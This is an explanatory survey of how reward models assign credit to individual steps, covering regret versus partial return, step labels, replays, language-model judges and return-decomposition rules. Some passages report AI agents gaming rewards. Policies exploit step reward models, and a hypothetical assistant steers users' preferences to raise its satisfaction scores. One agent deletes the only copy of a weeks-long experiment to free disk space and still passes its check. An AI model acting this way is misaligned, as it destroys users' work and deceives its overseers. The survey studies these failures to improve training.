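Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid to find out which formula describes people better. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either event ends the episode. Each move gives −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick road, while a coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. The researchers wanted bad driving to be easy to spot and the best route hard to find. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, explained the rewards as sums of money and let them practise. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 50 people and 1,812 judgments.

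Knox and colleagues scored each formula by its average log loss on held-out judgments, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choice the person actually made. Regret therefore predicted people's judgments better than partial return did, but neither predicted single judgments well. People also tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, even among pairs with the same difference in partial return, which is more direct evidence against partial return.

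The two formulas, regret and partial return, differed less in the policies they produced than in how well they fit human judgments. When the researchers trained on batches of about 180 judgments or more, both formulas always led to nearly optimal driving. With batches of about 18 to 90, regret did so more often. This weakens the claim that more data will not help, because in this game more judgments made partial return good enough for learning to drive, even though it remained an incorrect description of how people judge.

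The results for partial return also depended on which pairs were compared. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve those results, and without it the policies learned with partial return did worse than random driving. The second batch included segments in which the van finished early. Such pairs help determine the constant added to every step's reward, which cancels when segments have equal length and can make an agent avoid its destination.

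### Advantage mistaken for reward

Regret is a sum over steps, because each step's regret is the negative of its advantage under the best policy. A regression that adds up one number per step can therefore fit regret-based judgments. The numbers it finds are advantages, but the developers who use them mistake them for rewards. Knox and colleagues examine the consequences of this mistake in their 2023 paper.

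If the learned scores are exact advantages, treating them as rewards does no harm. The best step in every state scores 0 and every other step scores less, so the highest possible total is 0, which an agent gets by always taking the best step. This is true with or without discounting. The scores can also speed up training, because they show immediately whether a step was a mistake. In tests on 100 small grid tasks with simulated judges, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned scores than with the true reward. This may partly explain why Christiano and colleagues' robots sometimes did better with learned rewards than with true ones.

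Errors in the learned scores cause problems when the best step in a state no longer scores exactly 0. For example, suppose a coding agent has finished its fix. Submitting has an advantage of 0, and rereading a file first has an advantage of −0.05 because it wastes a little time. If the learned scores are all 0.1 too high, submitting scores 0.1 and rereading scores 0.05. An agent that takes the highest-scoring step will still submit, but one that maximizes the sum of its scores will get a higher total by rereading the file forever.

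Knox and colleagues found that such loops, stretches of behaviour that end in the state where they began, accounted for nearly all the harm. The agent never finishes if the best loop has a positive total, and it heads for an ending if every loop has a negative total, even when it should keep going. In 1,080 runs, the researchers compared agents that added up the scores with agents that took the highest-scoring step. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better. All the judgments came from simulated judges who followed the regret formula, so the experiment measures the damage from this mistake, not how often real judgments lead to it.

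One remedy is to extend the training segments past the end of an episode with steps that have zero reward. This moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Another is to choose the highest-scoring step instead of adding up scores across steps. This is correct if the scores are advantages, but if they are rewards, it overlooks steps whose benefits come only later. Developers therefore need to know what their human judges were evaluating before they can use the scores safely.

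Chatbot training may have avoided the problem by accident. It usually treats a complete response as one step and trains the model to maximize that response's score, ignoring the rest of the conversation. Ignoring later turns is unjustified if the scores are rewards but correct if they are advantages, because an advantage already takes those turns into account. Knox and colleagues think the advantage interpretation better explains why the method works, though they warn against relying on the partial-return formula elsewhere, because it often gives agents an arbitrary bias towards finishing or not finishing an episode.

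### Teaching judges to fit the formula

Developers could also keep the formula and change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human judgments.) They showed some people each path's partial return or regret, and trained others to work out one of these quantities. For a third group, they only changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

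In the table, agreement is the share of judgments that match those of a perfectly consistent judge who judges by the quantity in question. The first figure is for a control group and the second for the group the researchers steered towards that quantity.

| Intervention | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
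| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the quantity is only a proof of concept, because it requires the true reward, which developers don't have. Training is more practical, but teaching people to judge by regret had no effect once they moved to a new game with different rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since these people reported more difficulty concentrating. Their agreement with regret was also high to begin with. Rewording the question takes almost no effort and moved people about ten points towards partial return, but it did not move them towards regret.

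The control groups' judgments agree with regret more than with partial return in all four experiments, which supports the 2022 result. People also seemed to find regret the more natural rule. Those trained to judge by partial return in the original game rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7 on average, while those trained to judge by regret rated theirs at 6.3.

The groups were small, with about 40 people each for the on-screen figures and 9 or 10 for everything else. In the rewording experiment, the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants for poor understanding or inattention, so the results come from people who understood the game and its rewards unusually well.

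Closer agreement with the formula did not guarantee better rewards either. After people had learned to judge by partial return, the partial-return formula produced good policies less often from their judgments than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues traced this at least partly to a shortage of pairs in which one path ended early. The pairs people saw therefore left part of the reward undetermined. Results improved when the researchers added 50 simulated comparisons in which one path reached the destination early.

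### Judgments that depend on what came before

Partial return and regret both assume that the state contains everything that matters to the judge. But a judge who watches an episode from the beginning may remember things the state leaves out. People may care about the order of an agent's actions, for instance, or their mood may change as they watch. Psychologists have also found that people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end.

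Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, let the reward of a step depend on a memory h as well:

return = sum over steps of R(state, step, h)

A second function updates h after every step, and the reward model has to learn both functions from the returns of whole episodes. In one of the five tasks the researchers used, an agent earns points in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, but the state records only its position. In another, the agent loses points for the treasure during the first 50 time steps and earns points for it afterwards. The researchers compared a reward model without memory to several built on an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from step to step.

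Early and colleagues' comparison of models on the key task is direct evidence that one model can predict returns more accurately than another but step rewards less accurately. The model without memory had an average squared error of 7.76 on returns, compared with 0.39 for the best all-round design, which learned a reward for each step and added them up. A simpler LSTM did slightly better on returns, at 0.36, but its errors on single steps were about ten times as large. It learned only to predict a total, and the researchers obtained its step rewards by measuring how much the prediction changed from one step to the next.

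The policy needs the memory too. Agents that received the true rewards but could not tell what had happened earlier performed badly, because they could not know whether the treasure was worth visiting. These experiments used programmed rules instead of human judges, and numerical returns instead of comparisons. They show that a reward model can recover this kind of dependence on history if it exists, but not how much human judgments depend on history. On almost every measure, the best design with memory outperformed the model without memory, which was trained on clean labels, until at least 30% of its own labels were swapped.

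Reward models for language-model agents usually read everything that came before a step, so in principle they already have the memory. But when a step's reward can depend on everything before it, assuming that judgments are sums rules out little. Any way of judging an episode can be written as a sum if each step's reward is the change it makes to the verdict on the episode so far. This works even for a judge who rejects an episode over a single bad step. Putting the entire return on the last step would fit the same judgments equally well. A sum can therefore always match the totals, but assuming one doesn't determine how to divide them among the steps.

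### Judges who reward luck

The delivery game has no chance events, so it cannot show whether people judge decisions or results. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied this question with football (soccer) shots that hit the goalpost or crossbar, where a few centimetres decide whether the ball goes in. They write in The Conversation that they collected 2,387 such shots that went in and 10,679 that bounced away. They matched the goals with misses struck from within 45 cm of the same place.

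The matched shots showed no visible difference in skill. Yet sports journalists gave the scorers much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one. Better play after the goal did not explain the difference. A journalist could defend the higher rating by arguing that even a lucky goal helps the team. The extra playing time is harder to defend, because a lucky bounce does not make a player more likely to score in the next match.

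This counts against the strict regret formula, which gives a good decision the same credit however it turns out. Knox and colleagues acknowledged this assumption in 2022 and suspected that people can judge either way depending on their instructions. A compromise formula uses the change in expected return, which is the reward received plus the change in V*. It gives credit for luck but also for where the agent ends up. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it in a version of the delivery game with tunnels that lead to random exits. Without any steering, people's judgments agreed with it 67.8% of the time and with strict regret 65.9% of the time, a difference too small to separate the two formulas with ten people per group.

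Judging episodes by their results can give a step reward the wrong sign. Suppose a coding agent deletes a lock file without checking whether another program is using it. In 70% of cases the deletion saves time and is worth +1, and in 30% it corrupts the project and is worth −10, so its average value is −2.3. Judges compare episodes that contain the deletion with episodes that don't but are otherwise worth the same. If they judge by results, they prefer the episode with the deletion 73% of the time when it works and almost never when it fails, or about 51% of the time overall. A reward model that scores the deletion only from what the agent knew at the time will therefore give it a slightly positive reward.

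A judge can reject an episode only once, however disastrous it was, so the many small successes outweigh the few large failures. More comparisons of the same kind would only confirm that judges choose the deletion 51% of the time. If they judged by regret, they would choose it 9% of the time, and the reward model would learn the correct −2.3. Showing the reward model what happened after the deletion would also help, because it could then learn +1 for a success and −10 for a failure.

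### The case for keeping the sum

Defenders of summed reward can accept much of this and still prefer their model, because it is far easier to fit. The regret formula contains V*, which depends on the reward being learned, so the best policy has to be worked out again each time training changes the reward. In the delivery game, Knox and colleagues avoided this by preparing a set of policies in advance and using whichever did best under the current reward, but they describe the same calculation for large language models as an open research problem. In 2023 Hejna and colleagues found a way to learn a policy directly from regret-based judgments without calculating V*.

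Regret also requires more of the judges, who have to recognize good steps when they see them. That is reasonable for a van on a small grid but much less so for a coding agent, where a reviewer may not know which file was the right one to open until the tests have run.

Showing judges complete episodes removes part of the problem without a new formula, because they no longer have to guess what happens after a segment ends. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses whole episodes instead of segments for this reason. Its method starts from a human-written reward function and uses comparisons to learn corrections to the rewards of individual steps.

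Comparing whole episodes makes credit assignment harder, because each comparison has to correct the rewards across an episode rather than within a one-second clip. When the written reward ranks two episodes in the wrong order, training can either raise the rewards in the better one or lower those in the worse one, and the comparison does not show which to change. The researchers favour lowering them, arguing that written rewards usually fail by giving too much reward to some unwanted behaviour. Their experiments simulated judges using the Bradley–Terry formula, so they do not test whether people's judgments of whole episodes come closer to a sum of step rewards.

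## The view that steps must be judged or tested one by one

All the methods so far infer the value of individual steps from a judgment of the whole episode. Some researchers think developers should collect information about the steps themselves. A reviewer reading a coding agent's transcript can mark step B, rewriting the whole file, as a bad idea, even if steps A and B never appear separately in the data. Developers can also test a step by repeatedly restarting the agent just after it and counting how often the agent succeeds.

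Reviewers usually judge whether a step is correct, while restarting the episode from that step measures what tends to happen afterward. Much of the disagreement about step labels comes from treating the two as the same.

### Human labels for each step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision on a language task. A language model solved grade-school word problems line by line. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first line with a major mistake. Lines before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data, mostly because annotators disagreed or a problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

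They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether each solution's final answer was right. They then used each model to choose among 96 attempts at every test problem.

| How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers containing a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

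The two reward models did about equally well, and the gap in the last column is much smaller than the uncertainty from disagreement between annotators. The reward model trained on final answers had apparently learned to check steps. Its scores for single lines matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can spot a false line more easily than it can work out the answer in advance. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a false line rarely leads to the right answer. The step-trained model also started from the weights of the other one, which made similar results more likely.

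Outcome supervision did worse when used to train the policy directly. A model trained only to reach right answers made a reasoning mistake in 19.8% of the problems it answered correctly, compared with 11.4% for a model that imitated human-written solutions. In one case, it had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days. It correctly found six per day, stated that there are "2 days in a day", and multiplied to get the right answer of 12.

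In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative and usually stopped at the first negative one. The researchers mostly gave them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Although only 14.2% of solutions in the full dataset end in a correct answer, 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

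The reward model trained on these labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, given 1,860 attempts at each. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting. But the two reward models were trained on different solutions, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of step labels.

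To isolate it, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions and let their large step-trained model stand in for the human judge. They tried three kinds of label:

- **Steps:** the judge's label for each step, up to the first mistake.
- **Judge's verdict:** one label per solution, which is "correct" only if the judge accepts every step.
- **Final answer:** one label per solution, which is "correct" if the answer matches.

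Step labels did best at every dataset size, followed by the judge's verdict and then the final answer. Step labels could beat a final-answer check merely because the judge is stricter, since that check passes solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The judge's verdict is a better baseline because it applies the same standard as the step labels. The two give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one, step labels add only the location of the first mistake. A judgment of a whole episode lacks this information, so the gap between step labels and the judge's verdict is the best evidence here that this information matters.

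Lightman and colleagues also prefer this baseline, although they call the choice unclear. They attribute the earlier near-tie to scale because their curves suggest that a few step labels do about as well as many outcome labels, and that the advantage of step labels appears as more are collected. However, their experiments only selected among finished solutions and did not train a policy on the step scores.

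Labels of this kind also show whether a step is good or bad, but not by how much. If step A is labelled positive and step B negative, we still can't tell whether an agent should accept B to get A. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. This suits a proof, which a single false line can ruin, but it suits a long piece of work less well because every extra step lowers the score, even if that step is very probably correct.

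### Judges who do not know the plan

The company Pro Football Focus has for years produced a commercial version of step labels for American football. Its analysts watch every game and grade each player on each play from −2 to +2, with 0 for what they would expect. They try to grade the action rather than its result, so a quarterback gets credit for a good pass that the receiver drops. In September 2015 Aaron Rodgers threw five touchdown passes in one game and received a grade slightly below zero, because the graders thought his receivers deserved much of the credit. An analyst relying on the score would not have reached that conclusion. It is harder to say whether the conclusion was right, since nobody has a true value to compare the grade with.

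Coaches and players often object that the graders do not know which play the team called. A defender who lets an opponent run past may have made a mistake, or may have been told to leave that opponent to a teammate who forgot, and the recording looks the same either way. A single step by a coding agent can be just as ambiguous. Opening an apparently unrelated file may be aimless, or it may be the quickest way to rule out a cause.

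Judging individual steps is easier in mathematics because labellers can see the earlier lines and know the final answer. Uesato and colleagues note that even there, process supervision demands more human understanding than judging only the outcome. Engineers can judge a computer chip's layout by its power consumption and area, but judging each design decision would take detailed expertise.

Judges can also mark down a step that is better than any they would have considered. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, expert commentators at first thought the program's 37th move was a mistake. A grader scoring moves one at a time might have trained the program not to play it, but AlphaGo won the game, so the result counted in the move's favour.

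### Replaying from a step

A replay needs no human judge if a program can check the outcome. A model writes several continuations of the episode, often eight, starting right after the step being labeled, and the program checks how each one ends. The step's label is either the share of continuations that succeed or, in a simpler version, "correct" if at least one succeeds and "incorrect" if none does.

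*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used replays to label steps in mathematics without human annotation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained against the resulting reward model improved from 77.9% to 84.1% accuracy on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on harder ones. Also using the reward model to choose among several answers raised accuracy to 89.1% and 43.5%.

The label depends on what the model does after the step. Suppose a coding agent correctly reproduces a very hard bug, which it then manages to fix only 5% of the time. On an easy bug, it edits the wrong file, but a failing test exposes the mistake and it recovers 60% of the time. With eight continuations, the labels come out like this:

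| Step | Average share of successes | Chance that at least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step, hard bug | 5% | 34% |
| Wrong step, easy bug | 60% | 99.9% |

The simpler label marks the correct step as incorrect two times out of three and almost always marks the wrong step as correct. Requiring more than one success would catch some wrong steps but would reject even more correct steps on hard problems.

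In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on labels from replays, from a language model acting as judge, and from humans. The models scored 40.1, 46.5 and 56.5 out of 100, respectively, at finding the first error in a solution. The human labels did best even though their training set was the smallest, at about 264,000 samples against 860,000. Finding errors and picking right answers are evidently different skills, because the order reversed when the same models chose among eight answers, although only one point separated the best from the worst.

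The best way to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution also differed. For reward models trained on replays, it was best to use the last step's score, while for the others it was better to multiply the scores or take the lowest. This is expected if replay-trained scores are forecasts of the outcome, because the last forecast is based on the most information. Zhang and colleagues improved the labels by keeping only solutions for which the replays and the model judge put the first error at the same step. This discarded about 60% of the data, and the rest worked about as well as the judge's labels on the full set.

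Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, later compared replay labels with human labels from the dataset of Lightman and colleagues. The two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, and using a larger model for the continuations did not reliably improve agreement. A stronger model is more likely to finish after a correct step, but it is also more likely to repair a wrong one.

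Xie and colleagues had a second model read each successful continuation and discount it if it explicitly corrected the step under test. Agreement rose to 67–71%. This helps only with wrong steps that look good, because a failed continuation contains no proof that the earlier step was sound.

How serious these disagreements are depends on what the label should mean. Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness should not depend on who continues from it, which is reasonable for a line of a proof. But for an agent that can undo its mistakes, a wrong edit that it usually repairs does less harm than one it never notices. A replay may measure that harm fairly well and still contradict a human label.

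Replays also take a lot of compute. Testing each step of a 64-step episode with eight continuations means running 512 continuations, averaging about half an episode each, so labelling one episode takes about as much compute as running 256 full episodes. The developers must also be able to restore the situation after each step, which is simple for a mathematical proof or a folder of code but impossible once the agent has sent an email.

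### Success probability or advantage

The success rate after a step estimates the step's Q-value, which is the expected return from taking that step and then following a particular policy. *Math-Shepherd* and many later systems train their reward models on this estimate. Jia and colleagues prove that adding up these estimates as rewards can teach an agent the wrong behaviour even if every estimate is exact, whereas adding up advantages does not.

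Their two-step counterexample can be described with a coding agent. The agent first chooses between investigating a bug and patching the symptom, then works either carefully or carelessly. Investigating gives a result of 1 if the work is careful and 0 if it is careless. Patching gives 2/3 if the work is careful and 1/2 if it is careless. Suppose the replay policy always works carelessly and would itself have chosen to investigate.

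| Route | True result | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate, work carefully | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Patch, work carefully | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Investigating gets a Q-value of 0 because the replay policy wastes the opportunity. An agent that maximizes the sum of Q-values will therefore patch the symptom and lose a third of the best possible result. The error comes from double counting. Patching has a Q-value of 1/2 because even careless work from the resulting position gets 1/2, and the next step's Q-value of 2/3 includes that 1/2 again.

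The advantage subtracts the return already expected under the replay policy before the step, so each improvement counts only once. The advantages in an episode sum, on average, to the true return minus the replay policy's average return. Because the subtracted amount is the same for every policy being compared, these sums rank policies correctly even if the replay policy is poor.

In practice the advantages are estimates. If their mean squared error is ε, Jia and colleagues show that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most 2H√(Cε), plus any loss from the training algorithm. H is the number of steps, and C here measures how well the tested steps cover the steps that any possible policy might take. The guarantee is weak for long episodes. With 64 steps, a C of 2 and a root mean squared error of 0.01, it allows a loss of 1.8, although the highest possible return is 1.

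It is hard to estimate advantages this accurately from replays. A step's advantage is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it. If both rates are near 50% and each is estimated from eight continuations, the difference has a standard error of 0.25, far larger than the effect most single steps can have in a long episode. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 200 continuations for each rate. A reward model trained on many steps can average out some of this noise, but only by assuming that similar steps have similar values.

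Basketball analysts value single decisions similarly, except that they cannot replay a game. In 2014 Daniel Cervone and colleagues introduced expected possession value, the number of points a team can expect from its current possession, given where the ball and all ten players are. Cameras record these positions 25 times per second, so the estimate changes continuously. If a pass to an unguarded teammate raises the estimate from 1.0 to 1.3 points, the pass was worth 0.3 points, whether or not the teammate scores.

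To rate players, Cervone and colleagues compared what happened while a player had the ball with what an average player would have achieved from the same situations. This is close to an advantage with the league's average behaviour as the policy. Unlike raw Q-values, it does not credit a player for receiving the ball in a promising position. But the rating covers only the player with the ball, so a teammate who blocks a defender to free the shooter gets no credit. The model also has to predict from past games what an average player would have done, whereas replaying the situation tests the alternative directly.

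### Language models as judges

Asking a language model about each step is cheaper than paying an expert and requires no replays. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, use a general-purpose model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. Given the log of an episode, including whether the episode succeeded, the model estimates the probability that each step made progress. The researchers gave it no step labels or extra training. They standardized these probabilities across attempts at the same task and added them to the usual outcome-based credit.

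With a small language model as the agent, this raised success from 66.3% to 90.0% in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and from 59.1% to 72.2% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The judge cost less than $20 per training run. It helped most at the start of training. In the first round, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks. GRPO learns from differences in outcome between attempts, so these tasks gave it almost no training signal, but the judge could still distinguish a newly opened cupboard from a repeated move.

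The shopping task also shows that accurate judgments of individual steps can train an agent badly. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the judge rightly gave most purchases low scores, while searching and going back scored well. An agent trained on these scores would have learned to browse and stop buying. Fan and colleagues noticed this before training and compared each step only with others of its kind, such as one purchase with another, so that only the outcome influenced the choice between buying and browsing. The paper's title is optimistic, since its results are success rates in two simulated environments, which do not establish that the individual scores are right.

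Long, realistic tasks are much harder to judge. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the first mistake in agents' attempts at programming, computer-use and scientific tasks, some up to 200 steps long. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, so bad luck alone did not count. Two annotators agreed well on where the first mistake was (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

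Six language models did badly at the same task. The best found the first mistake in 26.8% of programming episodes and 32.3% of computer-use episodes. The six included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which have both since been superseded. However, larger models did no better than smaller ones, so size alone may not make newer models better at the task. Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on the annotations. Scout found mistakes more accurately than all six, including in scientific tasks, which were not in its training data. Using Scout to choose among an agent's attempts raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of computer-use tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on programming tasks.

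These results are compatible with Fan and colleagues' gains. A household agent's bad steps are often repeated or useless moves, which are easy to recognize, and scores that are right only on average can still improve training. Identifying the exact step where a long programming task went wrong is a stricter test. Scout's success suggests that human step labels are still worth collecting, at least to train the judges.

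In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) try to do without human labels. They insert marks for "correct" and "incorrect" after the steps of several solutions and measure the probability a language model assigns to each arrangement of marks. They then train a reward model to place the first error where the marks are most probable. The reward model located errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model judging solutions one at a time. Training took about 5.5 hours, compared with 4.25 for a version that learned from human labels, so avoiding expert labelling required little extra computing.

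The method could also give a very high score when every solution received the same mark, regardless of where the errors were, because the language model could easily continue the pattern. The researchers had to correct for this. A model can assign a higher probability to consistent marks than to correct ones.

### Comparing steps instead of scoring them

People and language models often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give either a score. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) uses such comparisons to assign credit to steps within an episode. Several episodes start from the same situation, and at a few points in them a judge compares every pair of episodes on what happened from that point on. A step's credit is its average result in these comparisons. The method uses no reward model. Language-model judges were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when comparing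 than when scoring.

When two steps are compared, however, their episodes have usually reached different situations, so a mediocre step from a strong position can beat an excellent one from a weak position. Yu trains a second model on the same comparisons to predict the winner from the two situations alone, then subtracts that prediction from the actual result. This reduces noise without changing the average direction of training.

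Step comparisons share some faults with episode comparisons. Both favour an option that usually wins but occasionally loses heavily, so the agent that deletes lock files would learn the same habit. Judges also struggle to compare two poor options. In a landing task, agents trained on a language model's comparisons always learned an extra requirement stated in plain language, but they landed far less often than agents trained on perfect comparisons. Early in training, most pairs were failures of nearly equal quality, and the model's judgments were little better than guesses. However, Yu found that fitting a reward model to the same comparisons was never better, and was worse when a sum of step rewards explained the comparisons poorly.

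### Steps that look good

Judging steps directly can also reward work that only looks right. Lightman and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves one back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with their original contents. Their reward model accepted a plausible step that counted five favourable cases out of 30, one for each colour. The correct count is ten, because Bob can return either of the two balls of the colour Alice moved.

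Training a policy on step scores rewards it for producing such lines. Gadetsky and colleagues report that policies quickly learned to exploit a step reward model trained on human labels, getting high scores without reasoning better. Their own reward model was less vulnerable but did not prevent this. Using a reward model only to choose among more attempts seems safer. Lightman and colleagues found that on the easiest problems, a reward model trained on final answers, but not one trained on step labels, did slightly worse as the number of attempts grew, because some of the extra attempts were wrong but scored highly.

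Supporters of step judgments reply that models can exploit outcome-based rewards too, and more dangerously. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant trained to maximize its users' reported satisfaction, which could increase its reward by influencing people to want things that are easier to provide. If people judge each action on its own merits, the assistant gets no reward for an action's later effect on their preferences. Labels from replays do not provide this protection, because they depend on a step's results.

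One of the cases collected by Rahman and colleagues shows how both kinds of check can fail. An agent building a software project ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find and finished the job. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The outcome check still scored the task as solved, and a judge reading only the command could easily approve it, because deleting a large directory looks like a sensible response to a full disk.

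## The view that a better rule can divide the total among the steps

Labeling steps and replaying episodes take a lot of work, whereas a program can often check an episode's outcome with very little. Some researchers therefore keep the whole-episode verdicts and change the rule that connects them to the steps. They mainly want to replace the sum of step rewards. With a sum, a lost comparison pushes every step reward in the losing episode down equally, whether or not the step contributed to the loss, so the model can only learn to tell the steps apart from other episodes. A different rule can treat steps differently within one episode.

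### Sharing out a finished total

An older approach keeps the total and looks for a fair way to divide it among the steps. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict an episode's return from the steps so far, then credits each step with the change in the prediction, a method called return decomposition. If the predicted result of a coding task starts at 0.5 and then moves to 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, the four steps get +0.1, 0, −0.5 and −0.1. Ideally, each share equals the difference between successive Q-values, because the agent can then judge a step by its immediate reward alone.

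Any division that preserves every episode's total leaves the best policies unchanged, but it can still assign credit too late, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe. The situation near the end of an episode often reflects what earlier actions achieved, so a network that predicts the return can rely on that situation and give the earlier actions no credit. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes later methods that fitted step rewards directly to the total, spread the total evenly across the steps, or fitted it using random subsets of the steps.

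For language models, *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun et al., 2024) divides the total reward among tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much its last layer draws on each token. A token with 5% of the attention gets 5% of the reward. This adds almost no computation, because the reward model computes the weights anyway. In a dialogue task, the average reward during training was 6.55, compared with 5.78 when the whole reward came at the end. But an even split reached 6.44, so most of the gain came from having a reward at every token rather than from weighting the rewards by attention.

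Attention weights are never negative, so every token in a response gets credit of the same sign. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the good and bad parts of a response look alike. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025), which builds step rewards from attention in a similar way, concedes that current methods cannot calculate the true immediate rewards from delayed rewards alone.

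Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. The members here are N pieces of text, and v(S) is the reward model's score for a response that contains only the pieces in S, with blanks elsewhere. Piece i gets

credit(i) = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

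Piece i's share is the average change in the score when piece i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the pieces. Suppose a reward model for positive film reviews scores an empty text at 0, "not" at −1, "boring" at −3 and "not boring" at +1.

| Order of arrival | Change from "not" | Change from "boring" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "boring" | −1 | +2 |
| "boring", then "not" | +4 | −3 |
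| Average (Shapley value) | +1.5 | −0.5 |

The credits add up to 1, the score of the whole phrase, and they can differ in sign. On a summarization task, policies trained this way averaged a reward of 4.35, compared with 2.85 with attention weights, 1.68 with an even split and 1.60 with a single final reward. On dialogue, the even split did worse than the single final reward (6.17 against 6.93), the reverse of what Chan and colleagues found.

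The exact calculation needs a score for all 2^N combinations, so Cao and colleagues group words into phrases or sentences and use an approximation whose computation grows with N². They also note that the reward model must score incomplete responses sensibly, which a program that checks only final answers cannot do.

Shapley values also reflect only what the reward model has learned. If the model has learned +5 for reproducing a bug and −4 for rewriting the file, but the true values are +2 and −1, the Shapley credits will be +5 and −4. A rule can correct this error only if it affects how the reward model learns.

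### Where each rule puts the blame

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, give an example with four steps and one fatal error. A solver has to count the ways to seat 14 delegates in a row so that each of three countries sits together. Step 1 correctly finds 6 orders for the countries, and step 2 correctly counts the orders within each country. Step 3 should multiply these counts to get 3,110,400 but gets 3,104,400, and step 4 reports that number as the answer.

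Suppose the only label is "wrong answer", and a partly trained reward model gives the four steps error probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4. Training must raise the predicted chance of failure, and the rule for combining the scores determines which steps' error probabilities rise. The table shows each step's share of the increase. A step's quality is 1 minus its error probability.

| Rule for the episode's score | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (error) | Step 4 |
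|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or average | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Minimum quality | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Maximum quality | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax-weighted sum, temperature 1 | 22% | 20% | 32% | 26% |
| Softmax-weighted sum, temperature 0.2 | 9% | 5% | 63% | 23% |

Taking the minimum quality is the same as taking the maximum error probability, so papers use both names for one rule. Taking the maximum quality suits other tasks, such as a search in which one good attempt is enough. The softmax-weighted sum falls between the average and the minimum because it gives more weight to steps that look worse.

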